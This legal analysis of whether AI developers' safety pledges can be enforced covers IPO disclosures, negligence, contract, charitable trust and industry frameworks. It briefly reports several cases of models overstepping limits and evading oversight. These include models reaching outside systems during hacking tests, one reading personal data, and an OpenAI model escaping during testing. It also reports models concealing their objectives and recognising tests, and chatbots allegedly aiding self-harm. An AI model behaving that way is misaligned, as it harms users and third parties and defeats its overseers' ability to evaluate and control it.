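Anthropic publicly filed its registration statement (Form S-1) on October 26, 2026. It had already made five confidential amendments, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026). At that stage, SEC staff may ask a company to expand its account of the risks. Further public amendments followed on November 2 and 10. The shares began trading on November 19, after a sale of about 980 million shares at $83 each, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Section 11 applies to the registration statement as it stood when it took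 legal effect, including its amendments, so it does not cover errors corrected before then.

Anthropic made few firm promises about safety in its IPO filing. It wrote that AI companies "must invest in safety and alignment", and *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes its belief that the market will reward trustworthy systems. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not untrue merely because it turns out to be wrong. Such an opinion can still mislead if the company omits facts about its basis that a reasonable investor would expect to hear. A share buyer who challenged Anthropic's belief about the market would have to contend with the company's admission, in the draft that Wang and Soni read, that the returns on its safety spending were unclear.

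Anthropic's S-1 states its warnings far more definitely than its promises. Anthropic describes its release decisions as judgment calls. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company does not guarantee that its safeguards are good enough or that it will spot every capability it ought to restrict. Its models sometimes recognize that they are being tested, which limits what the tests can establish. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a further warning that models have become better at concealing their objectives, which may reduce Anthropic's ability to measure how well they follow human intentions.

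Anthropic also declined to promise that it would slow down alone. Mowshowitz found that the filing treats pacing as something the whole industry must do. He thinks the company plays down both its willingness to pay for safety and the danger itself. Playing down the danger matters much more legally, because investors who buy its shares can sue if it understates a risk, whereas a company is free to be modest about its own virtues.

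Statements by Anthropic's staff could help investors argue that it did. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, wrote in September that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", as The State of AI reported. Anthropic would answer that it told buyers its technology could pose existential risks to humanity and acknowledged that people within the company share that concern.

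### When a long list of warnings protects the company

By the time of the sale, Anthropic's risk section had grown to 97 pages. SEC rules require a summary when such a section exceeds 15 pages, and its summary had 18 points, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*.

Investors cannot easily claim they were misled about a danger the company described to them. Under the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, which judges developed, specific warnings can protect a company from claims over an optimistic forecast. In 1995 Congress passed a similar protection for companies' predictions but excluded initial public offerings, so Anthropic has to rely on the judges' version for its prospectus. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic as saying that perhaps not even the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI incident. Given that warning, a buyer who loses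 money because such an incident was uninsured would have trouble claiming to have been misled.

Long disclosures do little by themselves to protect a company. A fact can count as undisclosed if the company buries it where no reasonable reader would find it. A general warning that things may go wrong doesn't neutralize a specific false statement, and a warning about the future doesn't excuse a false statement about the present. One New York judge compared a company that relies on such a warning to a hiker who tells a companion to watch for a ditch, knowing that the Grand Canyon is one foot away.

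Facebook warned investors that outsiders could misuse its users' data, but shareholders alleged that it already knew Cambridge Analytica had done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court in California let their case proceed, because a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question, so the ruling still applies in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based.

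Anthropic reported several bad events as having already happened. During evaluations of their hacking abilities, four of its models reached real computer systems outside the test environment, in sessions lasting 10 to 34 hours. One gained administrator access to a third party's system and read an individual's personal data. Anthropic attributed the incidents to a testing partner that left internet access on, and said it had found no evidence that the models deliberately tried to escape oversight. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) adds that the company had delayed training a new model for more than a month to improve its protection against theft. Because Anthropic disclosed these events, investors would struggle to bring a claim over them like the one against Facebook, though they could still sue if the account left out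 something important.

Warnings also go out of date. Under Section 11, courts assess the registration statement as of the date it took effect, but Anthropic must now file quarterly and annual reports. Once a model has caused harm, repeating a warning in those reports that one could do so may be misleading.

### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

While preparing to sell shares, Anthropic had to decide whether to describe one risk as possible or already present. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, has a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, a reference page on the policy, describes the threshold as compressing two years of progress into one. The threshold applies if the company observes or expects such a speed-up. The policy's current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026),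 also provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews of them.

In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic's February risk report missed the possibility that AI might substantially accelerate research before fully automating it. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the next report still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence, because the company's best tests had become too easy for its models.

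An amendment in early November moved closer to METR's view. Anthropic said it might soon reach the threshold but had not found that any current model exceeded it. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic also admitted it had not always noticed past accelerations immediately and might miss future ones.

On November 5, METR published the results of a months-long investigation inside Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought AI assistance probably accounted for most of the speedup. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. In a separate review, METR found that the August risk report had understated the acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz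 quotes Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, as writing that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, though she did not present this as METR's finding.

Five days later Anthropic amended the registration statement again and said it had met the threshold. It said this judgment was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

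Without that amendment, buyers could have argued that Anthropic was presenting as a future risk something it already had reason to believe was happening. The amendment removes most of that argument, but buyers might still object that the reference to future models plays down a speed-up METR had already measured. Anthropic could reply that METR's range was wide enough for honest people to disagree. Under *Omnicare*, the dispute would then be about whether Anthropic had left out facts that undercut its judgment.

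Buyers cannot easily tell whether it did, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, replied that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would show other developers how to go faster, but he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that investors can sue over an omission under Rule 10b-5 only if it makes something else the company said misleading. Section 11 also covers omitted facts that SEC rules required the company to state.

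The August report is a weaker basis for a suit. It was not the offering document for Anthropic's shares, and people who bought in November could read METR's criticism first. Someone who bought privately between August and November could sue under Rule 10b-5 but would have to prove intent or recklessness. METR's earlier objection would help the buyer, since it gave Anthropic notice of the gap. But Anthropic admitted that it sometimes noticed accelerations late, which suggests an honest mistake, and it had given METR the access that exposed the error.

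### Who could sue, and for what loss

Section 11 caps each buyer's recovery at the public offering price, which was $83 a share for Anthropic. The shares opened at $111.50 on their first day. Someone who bought at that price and later sold at $60 would have lost $51.50 a share but could recover at most $23, the difference between $83 and $60. While the shares trade above $83, buyers have no Section 11 damages. The companies that bought a further $26 billion of shares in a private placement, including Google and Nvidia, could not sue under Section 11 because the registration statement did not cover that sale.

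People who bought shares on the exchange may have trouble suing under Section 11. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court confirmed that plaintiffs must trace their shares to the registered offering. Most companies forbid insiders from selling for several months after listing, so any share on the market in that period must have come from the offering. But Anthropic let employees other than the founders sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day. Once those shares mix with the others on the exchange, a later buyer may be unable to prove that theirs came from the offering. People who bought directly in the offering at $83 don't have this problem.

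Investors who bought later can still sue under Rule 10b-5, which also covers what executives say outside the registration statement. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei said Anthropic would pace the training and release of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that he introduced this as an unequivocal statement and said the company would not bend to business or political pressure. His pledge is much firmer than the registration statement, in which Anthropic would not guarantee that its safeguards were adequate.

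An investor who sued over that promise would face the same difficulty as a consumer, because a sincere promise is not a false statement. Anthropic decides when it has enough confidence in a model, so the best evidence of insincerity would be an internal record showing that executives released a model despite staff warnings that it was unsafe.

The investor would also need to have lost money. If Anthropic broke the promise by releasing models faster, its share price might well rise, and shareholders would have no loss to recover until an accident or a regulator's action lowered the price. Keeping the promise could cost shareholders money sooner, but Anthropic warned in the registration statement that pauses in training could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

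## Negligence, contract and signed agreements

Deception and investor claims are about choices people made on bad information. Someone injured by a dangerous product, or whose child was killed by one, needs a claim that compensates for that harm, and the main candidates are contract and negligence. Contract law rarely helps, although it sounds like the better fit because the company broke a promise.

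### Why contract law rarely helps the people a pledge protects

A company that publicly announces a policy usually has not made a bargain that courts would enforce as a contract. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for security research, although its website suggested that it shared such records only with firms involved in the trip. Passengers sued for breach of contract. In 2004 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed the case, reasoning that broad statements of company policy don't generally create contracts and that the passengers had not claimed to have read Northwest's policy.

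An AI company's terms of service are a contract with its customers, but the company wrote them to limit its liability. OpenAI's consumer terms have capped its liability at $100 or the user's fees for the past year, whichever is greater. Such terms also commonly state that they are the entire agreement, which makes it hard for a user to argue that a promise on the company's blog is part of the contract.

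People can sometimes enforce a contract they are not party to, as a widow can when she claims on her husband's life insurance. These people, called third-party beneficiaries, have to show that the parties meant to give them a right to what was promised.

In 2005 factory workers in China, Bangladesh, Indonesia, Swaziland and Nicaragua tried this argument against Wal-Mart, which bought goods from their employers. Wal-Mart had written a code of conduct for its suppliers in 1992 and put it into its supply contracts. The code required factories to obey local rules on pay, hours, and forced and child labor. It also stated that Wal-Mart "will undertake affirmative measures, such as on-site inspection", to monitor them. Wal-Mart told the public that it improved these workers' lives. The workers alleged that Wal-Mart knew suppliers often broke the code, that only 8% of its audits in 2004 were unannounced,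 and that it pressed inspectors to write favorable reports. They also alleged that its low prices and short deadlines forced factories to break the rules.

A federal appeals court assumed that all this was true and still ruled against the workers in 2009, in *Doe I v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (FindLaw). The judges noted that the sentence about inspections appeared under the heading "Right of Inspection". The contract let Wal-Mart drop a factory that broke the code but set no consequence for Wal-Mart if it failed to inspect. The judges concluded that Wal-Mart had reserved a right to inspect but had not promised to use it. The factories had promised Wal-Mart that they would provide decent conditions, but the workers could not hold Wal-Mart liable when the factories broke that promise, because Wal-Mart had not made it.

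Many AI developers' usage policies have the same structure, forbidding customers to use a model for dangerous purposes and reserving the developer's right to cut off anyone who does. A person harmed by such a customer would probably have no more success suing the developer than the workers had suing Wal-Mart. The workers would have had a much stronger case if the contract had required Wal-Mart to inspect every factory twice a year for their benefit.

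### When a company takes on a protective task

Negligence does not require a contract, but the injured person must show that the company owed them a duty of care. A company generally has no duty to protect strangers from a danger that someone else created, but it can acquire one by volunteering. US judges often follow section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute. It applies to someone who undertakes a service for another party that they should recognize as necessary to protect a third person. They are liable for physical harm that the third person suffers from their carelessness if that carelessness increased the risk, they had taken over a duty that the other party owed to the third person, or someone relied on them.

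Suppose a chatbot company tells a school that it will alert a counselor whenever a pupil writes about suicide, and the school stops its own monitoring as a result. The company then lets the alert system fail, and a pupil dies after sending messages that should have triggered an alert. The company undertook a service plainly meant to protect pupils, and the school relied on it. The pupil's parents would have a good case even if they had never heard of the arrangement.

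A pledge to test whether models can help people build weapons is much harder to fit into section 324A. Nobody gives up a precaution of their own because of it. If the company skips the tests, a court would probably find the danger no greater than if the company had never promised them. The pledge may also be too general to count as a service to anyone. In *Artiglio v. Corning* (1998), women with silicone breast implants sued Dow Chemical, which had studied the toxicity of silicones for its affiliate Dow Corning, the maker of the implants. California's Supreme Court held that this general research did not amount to taking on responsibility for the implants' safety.

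Wal-Mart's workers tried this theory too. The court held that Wal-Mart had undertaken nothing beyond reserving its right to cancel contracts, so its inspections were voluntary and created no duty to protect the workers.

The UK Supreme Court gave more weight to a company's public statements in *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019). 1,826 Zambian villagers claimed that discharges from the Nchanga copper mine, run by a subsidiary of the London-based mining group Vedanta, had polluted the water they drank and used on their crops. The court had to decide only whether they had an arguable claim against the parent company. Vedanta had published a report describing how it set environmental standards for the whole group and implemented them through training, monitoring and enforcement. Lord Briggs, who wrote the judgment, thought this material could help to show that Vedanta had been involved enough in running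 the mine to owe the villagers a duty of care. He added that a parent company might also be liable if it publicly claimed to supervise its subsidiaries but did not, because it would have abandoned a responsibility it had accepted.

Vedanta settled in 2021 without admitting liability, so no court decided whether it owed the duty. The villagers also had an advantage over the workers who sued Wal-Mart, because Vedanta controlled the mining company while Wal-Mart's suppliers were independent. Even so, Lord Briggs's remark about public claims is the closest a top court has come to treating a published safety policy as a source of duty in itself. Wal-Mart's public statements about improving workers' lives played no part in the American court's reasoning.

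An AI developer often owes a duty of care without volunteering for one. California law requires everyone to take ordinary care in their own activities, and a developer builds and sells the model that causes the harm. In the Wal-Mart case, by contrast, the factories mistreated the workers. The duty is more doubtful where a user deliberately commits the harm, as in the suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting. Where a duty exists, the dispute is about how much care was enough, and a pledge is useful as evidence of that.

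### A company's own rules as evidence

A written safety policy can help prove that the company foresaw the danger and considered a particular precaution practical. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, California's Supreme Court held that a jury could consider the police department's own driving rules. Such rules reflect an informed judgment about which precautions an organization can take without defeating its purpose. The jury may still decide that reasonable care required more or less than the rules did.

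Other courts are more cautious. After a customer slipped on a puddle in an Indiana Wal-Mart, the trial judge told jurors they could treat the company's employee manual as evidence of what it believed ordinary care to be. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), the Indiana Supreme Court ordered a new trial. The justices reasoned that a company may choose to do more than the law requires, and that courts should not discourage this by turning its best practices into the legal minimum.

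If a plaintiff cited an AI developer's safety framework, the developer would rely on the Indiana reasoning. The argument works best for a framework that openly aims for best practice, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy does. It is less persuasive if the company described the same precautions as essential. Even under the Indiana ruling, a policy may show that the company knew about the danger.

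### What other firms do

A plaintiff can also point to what the defendant's competitors do. If most firms in a trade take a precaution, it is evidently affordable, and a firm that omits it has to explain why. A defendant can likewise use industry custom, by showing that no other firm took the precaution.

The leading American case on that defense began in March 1928, when two tugboats, the T.J. Hooper and the Montrose, were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast. Two barges sank in a gale. The tugs had no working radios, so their captains missed weather forecasts that would have sent them into shelter. The barges' owner sued the tug company under the towing contract, as Casebriefs recounts. The trial judge found that radios were almost universal on coastal tugs. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand found that only some tugs had them, but still held the tug company liable. He reasoned that radios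 were cheap and gave great protection, so the company should have supplied them whatever other companies did.

Hand accepted that reasonable care usually matches common practice. But he wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, so courts must in the end decide what the law requires. Judges still rely on this passage, and Syfert's *The Tj Hooper* (1932) lists later rulings that quote it, including a 1999 case about a train derailment in Ohio and a 2000 case about temperature-controlled cargo. Medicine is the main exception to Hand's rule, because most courts let doctors' customary practice set the standard of care.

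When California sued OpenAI, the company argued that every major lab faces the same challenge of containing its models. Hand's reasoning weakens that defense. If the available controls were a small burden compared with the danger, the absence of those controls at rival labs would not excuse OpenAI. But OpenAI could fairly reply that nobody yet has a reliable way to contain a capable model, whereas a tug company could buy a radio.

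Custom is also hard to prove when companies keep precautions such as insider-threat programs private, though a plaintiff could learn about them through discovery. Custom becomes easier to prove as more developers publish similar safety frameworks.

### How the Raine family uses OpenAI's policies

The parents of Adam Raine, the teenager who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. Strict liability requires proof that a defective product caused the harm, but not that its maker was careless. Whether a chatbot counts as a product is unsettled, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against another chatbot maker, Character.AI. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, according to *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of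 Teen Who Died by Suicide* (Watwe, 2025).

Much of the family's case is based on OpenAI's published rules for its models' behavior, later called the Model Spec. According to TIME, guidelines from July 2022 told the chatbot to refuse conversations about self-harm. In May 2024, shortly before releasing GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with guidance that the assistant "should not change or quit the conversation" and must not encourage self-harm. The family argues that OpenAI did this deliberately to keep users talking. Their lawyers' summary of the amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges that OpenAI removed safeguards twice before Adam's death, and says the family's theory has moved from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct. That change could matter for punitive damages, which California allows only for malice, oppression or fraud.

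On this point the family claims that the rule itself was dangerous and that the chatbot followed it. A mental health expert might defend the 2024 wording, since an abrupt refusal can leave a person in crisis feeling abandoned. The jury would then have to judge the quality of the policy. In their *First Amended Complaint*, the parents also claim that the Model Spec contradicted itself by telling ChatGPT to refuse requests about self-harm but also to assume that users had good intentions and not ask them to clarify.

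The family makes a stronger argument about what OpenAI knew and could do. They allege that its monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but never ended a conversation. ChatGPT does refuse requests for copyrighted text, so OpenAI evidently could build a firm refusal. But the family also says the same software rated the final image Adam uploaded as no risk, which supports their claim that the safeguards were defective better than their claim that OpenAI ignored a clear warning.

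They also cite promises that OpenAI allegedly broke. They say Altman moved the launch of GPT-4o forward to May 13, 2024, the day before a Google event, and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week. They contrast this with the Preparedness Framework and cite Leike's complaint about the promised computing power. But the framework then covered catastrophic risks, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Leike's team was working on future superintelligent systems. Keeping both promises might not have protected Adam. The allegations may persuade a jury that OpenAI rushed, but negligence also requires proof that the carelessness caused the death.

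OpenAI's answer, filed in November 2025, blamed what it called Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. It said he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and pointed out that its terms forbid minors to use the service without a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use it for self-harm. OpenAI was using its contract with a user as a defense against a negligence claim. The family's lawyers may also have trouble using the parental controls that OpenAI introduced that September as evidence of negligence. California does not let plaintiffs prove negligence by citing safety improvements made after an injury, although its courts allow such evidence in strict product liability cases.

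A later suit uses the Model Spec more precisely. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer with epilepsy who died in February, alleged that ChatGPT had planned her withdrawal from her seizure medication over about 25 days. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that the family contrasts the Model Spec's rule against reproducing copyrighted text, which users cannot override, with its guidance on regulated medical advice, which has lower authority. The parents argue that OpenAI therefore knew how to build the protection their daughter needed. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said she had used a model that it has since discontinued. A company might reasonably treat medical questions less rigidly, because many medical answers are useful and few people need a chatbot to reproduce copyrighted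 text, but that does not explain why the chatbot could help someone stop a drug without a doctor.

No court has settled how much weight such policies deserve. In November 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* described families in San Francisco who did not yet know whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

### OpenAI's founding promises in court

Elon Musk, unlike the Raines, had dealt directly with the people whose promises he sued over. He helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. He later accused Altman and Greg Brockman, another founder, of secretly turning it into a moneymaking business. In early 2024 he sued in a California state court over an alleged "Founding Agreement", which OpenAI said did not exist. He withdrew that suit and filed another in federal court that August. The new suit included a claim for breach of an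 implied contract, meaning one formed through people's conduct. He dropped that claim in October 2025 and chose to argue unjust enrichment instead, meaning that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit.

Musk's main claim was breach of charitable trust. When a donor gives money to a charity for a specific purpose, the charity may have to use it for that purpose. In 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's restructuring because she considered it "a toss-up" whether such a trust existed, Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* reported. In January 2026 she let the case go to trial. Her order, published by FindLaw as *Musk v. Altman*, confirmed that donors in California can enforce the terms of their gifts, which once only the attorney general could do. She left for trial whether Musk's gifts carried the two conditions he claimed, that OpenAI would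 remain a nonprofit and that it would be open source.

Musk also alleged fraud, which requires proof that a promise was insincere when made. In late 2017 Altman and Brockman assured Musk that they supported the nonprofit structure. In private notes that November, Brockman wrote that "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie", referring to a type of for-profit company. The judge thought the notes could suggest an intent to deceive. Such evidence is unusual, and Musk obtained it only through discovery.

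OpenAI argued that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk knew this and sued because he could not control the company (AP, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). On May 18, 2026, after a three-week trial, a nine-person jury took two hours to decide that he had sued too late. The jury found that he had known of OpenAI's conduct before August 5, 2021, three years before he filed (Swift and Miller, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*, 2026). Its role was advisory, but the judge adopted its verdict and dismissed the claims as "untimely" (Fortune, 2026).

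Once jurors found that Musk had brought his claims too late, the verdict form directed them not to consider whether OpenAI had broken its promises, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese legal commentary. The outcome therefore leaves open whether OpenAI is bound by its founding promises. Musk's lawyers asked the judge to enter an early final judgment so that Musk could appeal, but she had not done so when the commentary appeared some months later. In July she appointed a mediator, and NDTV Profit's *Musk-Altman Judge Sends OpenAI Battle To Mediator* noted that Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending.

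Musk had argued that OpenAI changed gradually and that he could not have seen the full extent until 2023. The jury's answer is a warning to anyone who relies on a pledge that the time limit for suing can start running before the company has finished abandoning it. His case would also have done little for safety, because Musk did not list it among the conditions of his gifts, even though the founders had agreed that "safety should be a first-class requirement". He could sue over those gifts only because he was a donor, and most of the people OpenAI promised to benefit are not donors.

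### What a signature adds

A signed agreement avoids many of these difficulties because it identifies who owes the duty and who can demand it. The table compares the claims.

| Who sues | Claim | What they must prove | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party to a signed agreement | Breach of contract | The agreement, the breach and, for damages, a loss | Damages; sometimes an order to perform |
| Someone outside the agreement | Third-party beneficiary | That the defendant made the promise and the parties meant the claimant to have a right to it | Much the same as for a party |
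| An injured person | Negligent undertaking | That the company took on a protective task and did it carelessly, plus increased risk, a duty taken over from someone else, or reliance | Damages for physical harm |
| An injured person | Ordinary negligence | A duty, a lack of reasonable care, and harm that it caused; company policies and industry custom are evidence | Damages |
| An injured person | Strict product liability | A defective product that caused the harm | Damages |
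| A donor | Breach of charitable trust | A gift for a specific purpose, and its use for something else | Orders protecting or restoring the charity's assets |

Clothing brands signed such an agreement after Rana Plaza, a building full of garment factories near Dhaka, collapsed on April 24, 2013 and killed 1,134 people. Many brands that bought from Bangladesh had codes of conduct like Wal-Mart's, but the codes did little to help the victims in court. Survivors and relatives sued Loblaw, a Canadian retailer whose supplier had worked in the building. Loblaw had hired an auditor to check working conditions there, but not whether the building was sound. Ontario's courts dismissed the case, holding that most of the claims were too late under Bangladeshi law and that Loblaw owed the workers no duty in any event.

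Three weeks after the collapse, brands began to sign the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh with two international union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the agreement covered about 1,600 factories. For five years the brands had to fund independent inspections, require suppliers to make repairs, and stop buying from any that refused. They also had to agree on prices and other terms that let factories afford the repairs. The workers in the Wal-Mart case had complained about low prices.

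If a brand broke the Accord, a union could take the dispute to a committee with equal numbers of union and company members and a neutral chair from the International Labour Organization. Either side could then demand arbitration, in which private judges make a binding decision. The agreement let the winner enforce that decision in the courts of the brand's home country.

The two union federations used the clause in 2016 against two brands, whose names remained confidential. They alleged that the brands had neither made suppliers fix hazards by the deadlines nor helped make the repairs affordable. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered the cases, and in 2017 the arbitrators ruled that the unions could bring them. Both brands then settled. One agreed in January 2018 to pay $2.3 million, a small sum for a multinational. Of this, $2 million was for repairs at more than 150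 factories, which the agreement was meant to secure, and the rest went to a fund supporting workers.

Wal-Mart and Gap refused to sign the Accord. Gap objected to the legal liability, and both joined a rival program, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which inspected factories but did not include unions as parties. By the end of 2018 the Alliance reported that its factories had finished 93% of their repairs, and the Accord reported similar progress. The right to arbitrate may not explain why the factories became safer. But the Alliance's members were under pressure to match the Accord, and a union would have had no claim against them if they had stopped.

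### OpenAI's agreement with California

OpenAI signed its agreement with a state. In 2025 it wanted to convert its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that also commits to a public mission. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state and could have opposed the change in court. Instead, he and OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding that October, and the restructuring went ahead. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts the nonprofit's remaining stake at about 26% and Microsoft's at 27%.

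Under the memorandum, the new company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. The Safety and Security Committee remains part of the nonprofit. It can require safeguards, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but is only an observer on the company's board. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, set similar conditions in a separate statement.

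These terms are firmer than anything in the White House commitments because OpenAI agreed to them in exchange for something it wanted and cannot change them alone. California's attorney general, as the other party to the memorandum, can enforce them. A ChatGPT user who tried to enforce them would face the same obstacle as Wal-Mart's workers, and would have to show that the memorandum was meant to give users a right of their own.

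Most of the safety terms govern who makes decisions and on what basis, rather than how safe a model must be. OpenAI could therefore comply with the memorandum and still cause serious harm if the committee approved a dangerous model in good faith. A power to halt releases also does little about a model that escapes during testing, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, although the committee can require other safeguards earlier in development. Bonta sued over that escape under other laws. The Unfair Competition Law is more useful to a state seeking money as well as changed conduct, because a breach of the memorandum would mainly support an order to comply.

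## How one company's pledge spreads through an industry

OpenAI's agreement with California binds only OpenAI. A less careful rival can carry on as before, so the public gains much more when a whole industry makes the same promise. Among AI developers' pledges, the safety framework has spread furthest, from one company in September 2023 to twelve by the end of 2025.

| Date | Step | Companies with a framework | What seems to have moved it |
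|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy | 1 | A nonprofit's idea and the hope that rivals would copy it |
| December 2023 to May 2024 | OpenAI and Google DeepMind follow | 3 | Imitation and British government pressure |
| May 2024 | Sixteen companies sign the Seoul commitments | 3 | Government convening |
| Later in 2024 | Naver and Magic publish frameworks | 5 | Imitation and, for Naver, the Seoul promise |
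| 2025 | Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42, xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA follow, several of them around the Paris summit in February | 12 | The Seoul deadline |

### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic (2023) credited the idea to ARC Evals, a research group outside the industry that later became METR. Anthropic modeled its own version on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions in laboratories that handle deadlier germs. OpenAI published a similar framework three months after Anthropic did, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

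Imitation explains part of the spread, but the British government also urged developers to adopt "responsible capability scaling" before the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, written in reply, called for every frontier developer to adopt such a policy. DeepMind published its framework four days before companies at the next summit, in Seoul, promised to produce such frameworks.

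On May 21, 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), committed each company to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, and the company would not develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risk below them. But each company chose its own thresholds and could change its approach later if it explained the change publicly.

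The deadline of the February 2025 Paris summit seems to have made a difference, since the White House commitments of 2023 had no deadline. Wildeford, who was in Paris for the summit, listed new frameworks from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, G42 and xAI, though xAI's was only a draft. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, still counted twelve in March 2026.

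Four more companies had joined the Seoul commitments by then, for a total of 20, so eight signatories had not kept the promise to publish a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were IBM, which had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral, a French company, missed a deadline that fell at a summit in Paris. The commitments include no penalty for failing to publish.

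Companies copied the format more fully than the substance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve documents and finds thresholds for dangerous capabilities in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI lacked such conditions, although all four had agreed in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not control. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same twelve companies and calculated that a company combining the best practices found across the group would score only 54%, three times the median of about 18%.

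Governments also found it easier to get documents from companies than to change how the companies behaved. Four leading developers had agreed at Bletchley to let officials test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

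Customers seem to have contributed little to the spread, which fits the evidence that shoppers rarely act on a company's social record. Employees have pushed hardest to go beyond frameworks. In July 2026, senior staff at several leading developers signed a statement that acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development and asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Law became more important after the first wave. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, 2026).

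### Why a company may let its rivals do the work

A pledge that improves an industry's reputation benefits every firm in it, including those that do nothing. Suppose an industry has ten equal firms, and a precaution costs each firm $10 million. Each firm that takes the precaution improves the industry's reputation, which is worth $2 million to every one of the ten. If all ten take it, each spends $10 million and gains $20 million. But a firm that drops out saves $10 million and loses only $2 million, so every firm has a reason to drop out. If they all do, each ends up $10 million worse off than if all had taken the precaution.

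A free rider is a firm that benefits from an industry's code without contributing to it. It can stay out of the code altogether. Jennifer Nash, who studies such codes, points out that firms can enjoy many of the benefits of a trade association's work, such as lobbying, without joining. A firm can also join and then not do the work, which is harder to detect. Economists call this moral hazard. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists it alongside adverse selection, in which the worst firms join because they have the most to hide.

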